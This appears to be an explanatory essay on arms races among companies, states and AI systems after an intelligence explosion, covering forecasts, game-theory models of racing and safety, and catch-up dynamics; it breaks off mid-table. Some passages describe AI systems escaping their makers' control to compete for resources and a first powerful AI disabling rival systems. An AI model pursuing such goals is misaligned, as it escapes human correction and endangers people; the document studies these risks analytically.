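# Arms races between powerful agents after an intelligence explosion, and the value they could destroy

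## What is a race between intelligent agents after an intelligence explosion?

An arms race after an intelligence explosion is a rivalry among companies, states or AI systems that hold, or will soon hold, far more power than any organisation has today. The rivals compete first to build the most capable AI, and then for the energy, matter and territory that such AI could use. The competition could use up or ruin much of what they are competing for, whoever wins.

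An intelligence explosion here means a period in which AI systems do most AI research, so each generation speeds up development of the next. People who expect one usually expect it to end in superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly every intellectual task.

### The idea of an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one, and so on. Good called the first such machine the last invention people would need to make. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* quotes the condition he attached, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Good thought it more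 likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000. He also thought human survival depended on building it early, so his account already included a case for hurrying.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the argument for an intelligence explosion into steps to see where it might fail. The weakest step is an assumption he called the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its maker, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in fifty generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it started, so there is no explosion. Chalmers took this possibility seriously but thought a different obstacle more likely, that people or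 the AI systems themselves would choose not to go on. Competition could weaken that obstacle, because a developer who would like to stop may not dare to while a rival continues.

Fifteen years later, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) tried to quantify the consequences in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They measured the research effort of AI systems by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimated that AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, about tenfold from efficiency and 2.5-fold from additional hardware. This growth makes little difference to total research effort while the AI share is small. Once AI effort equals human effort, the total starts to grow at roughly the AI rate.

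*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would take about 600-fold growth in research effort, after accounting for ideas becoming harder to find as a field matures and for researchers duplicating one another's work when they work in parallel. The paper raises this figure to 10,000-fold to allow for delays from laboratories and physical experiments. In its conservative scenario, research effort still grows ten million-fold after AI matches human researchers, even though training runs stop growing and AI sets off no self-sustaining loop of software improvement. The paper concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. The gap between 10,000-fold and ten million-fold leaves room for large errors in the growth rates, but the conclusion is less secure if thinking cannot replace slow experiments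 in the fields that matter most.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the pace by replaying the years after 1925 at ten times their speed. In that replay, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Rivals in an intelligence explosion might have to settle disputes that quickly, unless their institutions sped up too.

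### How much AI research AI already does

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

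The speed-up is quite uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case.

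Cotra, who works at METR and took no part in the study, argued that a doubling of the overall pace implies a much larger increase in the researchers' own productivity. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as on better methods, so if better methods alone are to double the overall pace, progress in methods has to run perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times the labour. Cotra put today's figure at around ten, because the easy discoveries are made first, and noted that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The agreement between the two numbers is weak evidence at most, because the square-root rule is an assumption and people judge their own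 productivity badly.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. One standard exercise is to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude reached about 52 times the starting speed, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. People were still better at deciding which problems to work on and which results to trust. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached recursive self-improvement, which it defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy.

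Some researchers regard such talk as salesmanship. Scientific American quoted Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, on the "hype train" that the big companies were boarding. METR, an outside team, examined internal data and found a real acceleration, which partly answers that complaint. It is harder to say whether the acceleration will cause further acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up within a year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that Anthropic's redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

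### The contenders and what they compete for

Companies are the most visible competitors. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) described Anthropic, OpenAI and others as racing to automate AI research. States also compete, either by building AI themselves or by backing companies that do. Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the government might try to prevent AI from surpassing humans. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would make a foreign power more likely to build such AI first.

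AI systems could also become contenders after a loss of control, in which they act on goals that their makers did not intend and can no longer correct. Such systems would have reason to compete with people even if they were not hostile, because a wide variety of goals are easier to achieve with more resources, as Shulman and Armstrong observed in 2011. Several such systems with different goals would have the same reason to compete with one another.

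These contenders can compete in two quite different kinds of race. A development race is a competition to build a decisive level of AI first. Its typical danger is that a developer skips tests or gives its systems more freedom because a rival is close behind. A resource race is a competition between already powerful agents to seize matter, energy, territory or computing capacity. In this race, the AI may work exactly as its owner wishes, and the danger is that the owners harm each other and damage what they are fighting over. The prizes also differ, since both sides can have a new training method after one copies or steals it from the other, whereas two power stations cannot both use the same sunlight.

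The first race can lead directly into the second. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a company or country at the frontier might use a temporary lead to buy mineral deposits and sites for power generation before others see their worth, or to build huge solar farms on the high seas or in space, where the law is unclear. Cheap robots would make this possible. Once machines can mine, build and repair without human labour, factories can build more factories, and the paper suggests that industrial output might double every few years or even every few months. Production would have plenty of room to grow, since human energy production is about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

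Faster growth also widens a lead. Suppose one country follows the same growth path as another, a year behind. If output doubles every year, the leader's output is twice the follower's. If growth speeds up until output doubles every month, the same one-year lag leaves the leader's output about 4,000 times the follower's. This assumes that the follower cannot catch up by copying, buying or stealing what the leader has.

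A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let an agent overpower all its rivals without unacceptable losses. An agent that used such an advantage could become a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level that no rival can challenge. If no agent gains one, the outcome is multipolar, meaning that several agents of comparable power remain after the intelligence explosion. They can keep racing for resources as long as any are left to seize.

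### Two games of racing and restraint

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to race or to hold back for as long as safety work requires. Each cell in the table gives illustrative scores for A and then B, where higher is better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
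| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had held back. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. It need not be good for anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both sides to race. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium, because either side could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing instead.

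In another version of this game, two payoffs are different. Racing alone still brings victory, but it is worth only 3 because it carries a serious risk of losing control of the AI. Joint restraint is worth 4 because it gives both sides a safe technology.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained too, but fears being the only one to hold back. Joint restraint and a joint race are now both equilibria, and which one they reach depends on what they believe about each other. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so restraint is better when *p* is greater than one half.

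The trust A needs rises quickly as the consequences of misplaced trust get worse. If the score for holding back alone falls from 0 to −4, because A would find life after B's victory very bad, A should hold back only when *p* exceeds five sixths. In models of races, this kind of dread is called enmity, which is how much a party loses if a rival wins safely, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (as bad as disaster).

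The two dilemmas also need different remedies. In a trust dilemma, inspections that let each side see the other holding back may be enough. They are not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because a side gains by racing even when it knows its rival is holding back. Preventing that race requires changing the scores, for example by penalizing racing or giving the loser a share of the winner's gains.

### What it means to destroy value

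A race destroys value when its outcome is worse than another that was possible, by the standards of the parties or of an impartial judge. A race could therefore leave everyone richer than they are in 2026 and still destroy most of the value they could have had. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the two sides score 2 in total when they could have scored 6, so the race destroys 4 points of value.

A resource race can destroy value even without an accident. For example, two equally strong powers might fight over a resource worth 100 and spend 30 each on the fight. This is a contest, in which each side spends resources to raise its chance of winning a prize and does not get them back. One side wins the 100, but together they have spent 60, so each could expect to gain only 20 at the start (half of 100, minus 30). Both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each side more than 20.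 The set of such divisions is called the bargaining range. Rivals may still fail to reach a deal within it because of a commitment problem, in which one side will later have the power and the motive to break the deal, and the other knows it.

The parties' own valuations of an outcome leave out its effects on everyone else. Two powers could peacefully divide the solar system and be entirely satisfied while billions of people got nothing. Chalmers distinguished an outcome's value for a particular person, and for those that person cares about, from its value from a neutral standpoint. People can disagree about the neutral value too. Chalmers wrote that the complete replacement of humanity by nonhuman systems would plausibly be bad for us, but anyone who ties the value of a life to its intelligence and complexity has a case for calling it good. Estimating what a race would destroy, whether through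 accident, war, waste or the wrong winner, therefore requires an ethical view as well as a forecast.

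## Would an intelligence explosion leave one leading power or several?

The leader in an AI race might be only a few months ahead when AI research starts to accelerate. At the usual pace of progress, a lead that short would not let it dictate terms to a rival. Shulman and Armstrong argued that an intelligence explosion could change this, because the leader would make much more progress in those months. Whether it could then dominate depends on how soon its rivals catch up and how well they can defend themselves in the meantime.

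### How a few months become several years

Shulman and Armstrong compared the race for AI with the race for nuclear weapons. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in 1945, followed by the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. These gaps are long, given how much the Soviet Union and Britain had learned from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb. Soviet spies had infiltrated it, and Britain had formally taken part. Even so, the American monopoly lasted only four years, and extending it would have required a great deal of money and caused many deaths. Shulman and Armstrong thought a state with an intelligence explosion under way could keep its monopoly with far less expense and loss of life.

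Multiplying such a state's lead by the speed-up in research gives an estimate of how far it would pull ahead. If research runs ten times as fast, a state with a six-month lead makes five years of ordinary progress before its rival's explosion begins. The table gives the gap for other leads and speeds.

| Lead | Research twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Thirty times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 10 months | 2.5 years |
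| 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 15 years |

The twofold column is close to the acceleration METR found at Anthropic in 2026. At that pace, even a six-month lead equals only a year of progress at the normal rate.

The calculation assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader during the delay. It also treats progress as a single quantity, but a country could be 15 years ahead in software and barely ahead in submarines, because submarines take years to build however good the designs are. Shulman and Armstrong thought a leader was much more likely to be able to disarm a nuclear-armed rival safely if it was many generations of technology ahead. They did not expect any one generation to be decisive against the generation just before it.

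### How long the lead keeps growing

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) examined how explosive AI progress could become. He concentrated on what he called the generation time, which is how long one cycle of AI improving AI takes. He illustrated its importance with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years.

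No one expects capability to literally become infinite by a finite date. Ord showed that this could happen only if the lengths of successive trips around the loop, *T*ₙ, add up to a finite total while the gains in capability from those trips, Δ*A*ₙ, add up to infinity. If every trip takes at least some fixed amount of time, the first condition fails, no matter how large each gain is.

Ord thinks it very likely that there is a minimum time for each round of improvement. Replacing the most advanced chip-making technology could take decades, and designing a better way to train models takes months. AI can redesign its own scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, in seconds, but those improvements would soon run out if nothing else changed.

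If no doubling in Solomonoff's model can take less than three months, computers become 32 times faster in the first four years and 16 times faster in each year after that. A leader six months ahead of a rival on the same path has computers about 1.2 times as fast as the rival's while speeds double every two years, and four times as fast once they double every three months. The ratio then stays at four until the leader nears a ceiling set by its chips, algorithms or training data, when it shrinks if the rival can reach the same ceiling. Ord cautioned that an explosion might instead stall early because of limitations in the AI that started it, so two explosions need not end at the same level. A leader that wants to make a temporary advantage permanent would have to act while the ratio is high.

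Ord told Wiblin (2026) that AI improving itself probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. But a lead can grow dangerous without one. Ord points out in a paper that a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. That would be enough to produce the five-year gap in the table.

The leader's advantage also depends on what AI has to improve. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguished explosions by the feedback loops they require. In a software intelligence explosion, AI can accelerate progress using existing chips, just by improving algorithms and training data. An AI-technology explosion also requires AI to design better chips. A full-stack explosion requires AI to expand chip production too, by building factories and their supply chains.

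A software explosion could happen inside one company's data centres within months, so it is the type most likely to leave a single leader. A full-stack explosion would take longer and depend on mines, power stations and factories in many countries, whose governments could demand a share or build industries of their own. However, an industrial lead might last longer once someone had it, because a rival cannot steal a factory overnight as it could an algorithm.

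### How rivals catch up

Theft could erase a software lead almost completely. A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can use the model if they have enough chips to run it. By contrast, after Soviet spies stole designs for the atomic bomb, Soviet engineers still had to make the plutonium.

Rivals can also learn from what a leader releases. Developers publish papers on new methods, and some release their models' weights for anyone to download. If a company only sells access to its model, rivals can still use distillation, which means training their own model on the stronger model's answers. A leader could close all of these routes by no longer publishing and using its best system only for its own research, which would leave rivals with little except espionage and hiring its staff.

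Physical bottlenecks can help either the leader or its rivals. If the leader has to wait a year for new chips, its rivals have a year to copy its software. But if the leader already owns most of the world's chips, the same shortage keeps its rivals from using the copied software.

### When a lead is enough to win

A leader gains a decisive strategic advantage only if it can defeat its rivals before they can resist. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled this in a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*. They assumed that the first powerful AI system aims to disable any other system that might interfere with its plans. In their model, an attack fails if the rival has a defence ready and otherwise disables the rival permanently.

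Let *A* be the time needed to prepare the attack, *D* the time needed to prepare a defence, and *L* the rival's lag. Count from the day the first system becomes able to plan an attack. It strikes on day *A*. The rival reaches the same stage on day *L* and has its defence ready on day *L* + *D*. There is a single winner if

*A* < *L* + *D*.

Suppose the leader needs 30 days to prepare an attack, and a rival 15 days behind needs 3 days to prepare a defence. The rival's defence is ready on day 18, so it survives. If the rival is 60 days behind, it loses, because its defence would not be ready until day 63. If both systems take the same time to become powerful, that time does not affect the outcome in this model, because it delays the attack and the defence equally.

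Nobody knows these times precisely, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also worked with probabilities. They treated the three times in the first example as normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3 days for the attack, 1 for the defence and 3 for the lag. *L* + *D* − *A* then has a mean of −12 days and a standard deviation of about 4.4 days. The chance that it is above zero, which would produce a single winner, is about 0.3%.

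A second example in the draft starts from the belief that lags last months while attacks and defences take days. The lag is then almost certainly longer than the attack time, which makes the probability of a single winner at least 92%. This figure is an illustration of the method, not a forecast, because it depends almost entirely on the assumption that an AI system could permanently disable a rival after a few days' preparation.

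In cybersecurity, attackers can sometimes move faster than defenders. *Open-weight models*, a running summary by the AI research group Epoch AI, describes a test from October 2026 in which a model called GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. This doesn't show that one power could permanently disable another. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also noted that defenders may gain the advantage when both sides invest heavily, because defenders can eventually find and repair most weaknesses.

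The threat of retaliation can preserve a multipolar outcome even when an AI system would probably win if it attacked. Suppose the system values victory at 10, peace at 6 and a failed attack at 0. Attacking is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60%. If a failed attack is worth 5, because the rival can do little in return, the chance only needs to be above 20%.

Additional rivals also make attacks less attractive. An AI system with an independent 92% chance of defeating each of five rivals has only a 66% chance of defeating all five. The system may also be unsure whether it is in the lead. If a secret rival is ahead, preparing an attack leaves the system undefended when that rival strikes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expected that several systems would be more likely to survive if there were more contenders and more doubt about who leads. They thought the survival of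 several would be safer for humanity on balance.

### Could superintelligence disarm a nuclear power?

In the model above, a rival starts to prepare its defence only after it has built powerful AI, but states with nuclear weapons already have a defence. The political scientist James Fearon argued in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even superintelligence would be unlikely to overcome this defence.

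The leader would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at about the same time or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. To destroy them, it would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that no one can test realistically. If the operation had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, it would succeed only 37% of the time. A real plan would include backups, but Fearon doubted that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate its chance of success. If the estimate was wrong, the leader could lose several cities.

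The rival could also make the task harder by deploying decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks and moving missile submarines into large inland lakes. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because the rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's country in advance. The leader could not rely on superior wealth either. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

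Fearon made an exception for AI that could control the minds of the people in charge of nuclear weapons. He also accepted that AI might weaken existing nuclear forces until their owners adapted. And he accepted that a state with better AI might seize territory that its rival did not consider worth a nuclear war.

Fearon disagrees with Shulman and Armstrong mainly about whether the defender would have time to respond. A power with the equivalent of a 15-year lead might find weaknesses in a rival's nuclear force before the rival knew they existed. It would still have to build the sensors and weapons to exploit them, and Fearon stressed how many factories and organisational decisions it takes to turn a brilliant idea into a working military system. His argument is therefore strongest early in an explosion, when AI research has accelerated but industry has not. It would be weaker against a leader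 whose robots could replace its whole arsenal in a few months.

Nuclear deterrence also protects only some of what rivals might compete for. Without attacking a nuclear-armed rival, a leader could still grow a thousand times larger than it, or claim most of the resources beyond Earth. Two powers would remain, but one would control nearly everything. Fearon did not address AI systems acting on their own behalf, which might have no cities for a rival to threaten.

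### The gaps in 2026

The leading AI companies appear to be close together. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists the standings on 1 September in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests. The top four models were all closed, meaning their developers had not released the weights. The best open-weight model was only three points behind the leader, so the four closed models were within three points of one another. The index covers only public models, so it would not show a lead in unreleased ones. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have similar computing power. Epoch AI cites forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for each company.

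The gap between open-weight and closed models is a rough guide to how quickly capabilities spread. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have been about four months behind since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

These figures may be too small. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed models by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. The lag was also longer in hacking, which would matter in a conflict. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

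A short lag could matter much more if progress accelerated. Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of the tasks they could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. For closed models, that length was doubling every 5.5 months, so the best closed models could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open-weight models could. If the length doubled ten times as often, a 4.4-month lag would contain eight doublings, and the best closed models could complete tasks 256 times as long.

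The United States leads China by much more in computing capacity than in model quality. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. China has at least one larger site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a data centre, possibly used by ByteDance, with the equivalent of 123,000 H100s, about a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity.

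China cannot easily close this gap with its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The 2028 figure is so low because Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of the fast memory that AI chips need, and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Smuggled chips have made up part of the shortfall, providing about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's middle estimate.

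Computing power would matter even more once AI systems did most of the research, because it would determine how many of them a country could run. In the simplest version of the economic models that Ord reviewed, AI research labour equals computing power multiplied by software efficiency. With equally good software, 7.2 times the computing power would give the United States 7.2 times as many AI researchers as China. If progress rises with the square root of labour, the United States would advance about 2.7 times as fast. China's lag of a few months in 2026, when people still do much of the research, could therefore grow once AI systems do most of it.

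That advantage depends partly on what the United States sells to China. The Council on Foreign Relations, in an analysis that favours keeping export controls, calculated that receiving three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

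## Why would rivals accept risks that none of them wants?

The leading AI companies are so close that whichever is ahead could lose its lead by spending a few extra weeks on safety tests. They might all prefer a race in which everyone ran those tests, yet each might refuse to run them alone. Each developer chooses how much caution to give up, and that choice depends on how close its rivals are and how badly it wants to beat them. The prisoner's dilemma simplifies this to a choice between racing and holding back.

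### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice between speed and safety as a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect the risk, because the losers never finish.

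The maximum skill, μ, determines how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. If μ is 10, a team can gain only 1 point by dropping all its precautions, while differences in skill can be worth up to 10. If μ is 0.5, a team with no skill and no precautions beats a team with maximum skill and full precautions.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. Some governments might see a rival's success as almost that bad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind unacceptable.

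### What the leader does when everyone knows the score

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, so its payoff from winning is less than *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore stays behind as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

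The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

For example, if the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. The runner-up could overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but it already expects 0.2 from staying behind (half of the leader's 0.4). With enmity at 1, the leader would cut its safety to 0.2, and the risk would be 80%. The runner-up doesn't overtake in either case, because the leader takes enough risk to make overtaking unattractive.

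Both teams would gain if the same leader won with full precautions. In the example with enmity at 0.5, the leader's payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.5. But if the leader took full precautions, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.8 and expect a payoff of almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. The leader knows this, so it doesn't take full precautions.

The average risk depends on how large the gap between the top two teams tends to be. When *e* and μ are both 1, the gap never exceeds 1, so the leader's safety level equals the gap. If *n* teams fall at random on a line of length 1, they divide it into *n* + 1 segments, each with an average length of 1/(*n* + 1). The gap between the top two teams is one of these segments. The leader's average safety level is therefore 1/(*n* + 1), and the average risk of disaster is

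1 − 1/(*n* + 1) = *n*/(*n* + 1).

That is 2/3 for two teams and 5/6 for five. Armstrong and colleagues' general formula for cases where μ is no greater than *e*, 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), gives the same numbers. The numbers depend on two harsh assumptions, that losing is as bad as a disaster and that cutting corners can make up for any lack of skill, so they are not forecasts.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

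*Racing to the Precipice* also covers two cases in which teams know less. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With no information, teams don't know even that. This may sound odd, but a company can know exactly how many chips and researchers it has without knowing how hard the problem is or which approach will solve it. The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

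| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability μ | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving enmity or doubling the importance of skill lowers the risk in every case. The risk is always lowest when teams don't know where they stand. A small cut in safety then gives a team only a slightly better chance of winning, and makes its own AI more dangerous if it would have won anyway. When every team knows the gap, the same cut can guarantee a win in a close race.

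With two teams and *e* = μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half if it knows nothing about capabilities. If capabilities are public, the gap between the teams' capabilities is less than one half in three-quarters of races, and the leader then takes fewer precautions than it would have without that information. It takes more in the remaining quarter, but its average safety level is still lower.

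A race can be safer or more dangerous when teams know only their own capabilities than when all capabilities are public. With private information, weak teams take the largest risks, so a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the winner is reckless if the top two teams are close, even if both are very strong. Private information is therefore safer when skill matters a lot. When skill matters less and enmity is moderate, public information can be safer, because a leader with a clear margin can take precautions and still win.

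Additional teams raise the risk if information is public or absent, but can lower it if information is private. For example, if enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

The case for ignorance assumes that the highest score always wins, but research also involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which the lower-scoring of two states sometimes wins. A decisiveness parameter sets how much a lead matters. At a decisiveness of 1, a state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time, and at 20 it wins 98% of the time. In this model, public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs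 the danger of learning that they are close.

The Manhattan Project shows how not knowing a rival's progress can drive a race. American scientists hurried because they feared a German bomb, and Emery-Xu and colleagues recall Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail. Whether AI developers should reveal how advanced their systems are depends on how close they are to one another and how much a small lead is worth. Disclosure is most dangerous when small leads are worth a lot, and an intelligence explosion could make them worth more.

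### Racing for something that is bad on average

Developers may keep racing even when they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can perform a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. In the model, if there are enough firms, all of them race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that does it.

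Suppose a catastrophe costs every firm 100, a safe victory is worth 60 to the winner, and any firm's AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Reaching AGI first is then worth −20 on average, so no firm would build AGI if it were sure that no one else would. But if a rival gets there first, the firm's average payoff is −50, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. So if someone is going to build AGI, each firm would rather do it itself. Dziuda made this point in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work. This preference may explain why some company leaders warn about AI while investing billions in it. They may also support regulation because a rule that binds everyone relieves them of the pressure to keep up.

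*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if a catastrophe is equally likely and equally harmful whoever deploys AI first, it lowers the value of going first and of going second by the same amount. A larger catastrophe therefore doesn't deter anyone, because the advantage of going first stays the same. This argument leaves out the possibility that a careful developer's AI is less dangerous than a careless one's. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams control their own safety levels, and the risk of disaster restrains them, but not enough.

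Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that splitting a fixed amount of resources among more firms makes the industry faster and more dangerous, because each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it doesn't always raise the risk. When there are few firms, the extra resources can support enough additional safety work to lower it. Limits on chips could therefore raise the risk in an industry with few firms, although this result assumes that firms would use the extra resources for safety.

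*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) considers a competition in which any player's AI can cause a disaster, even if that player doesn't win. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI more competitive, but beyond some unknown point they destroy everyone. The danger depends only on the least restricted AI, so a player that is more careful than its most reckless rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. All the players therefore end up with the same restrictions, and the player most eager to win determines how loose they are.

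In this model, the danger is greatest with two players, provided that even the most eager one values victory less than it fears the catastrophe. With more players, a slightly stronger AI is less likely to change who wins, so each player gains less by loosening restrictions. The two results differ partly because of what a new competitor adds. One that takes a share of the existing researchers and chips shifts those resources towards speed, but if the danger depends only on the most reckless player, adding a more careful one does not increase it.

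### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

A developer might go too fast because it wants to beat its rivals or because it ignores the harm its own accident would do to them. Gan (2026) tried to separate these motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, which always gets 5%. The more computing power a lab puts into capability research, the sooner it gets through what Gan calls the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

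A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win it. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Gan took the main numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which labs at full speed take 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. The table compares going at full speed with other arrangements.

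| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
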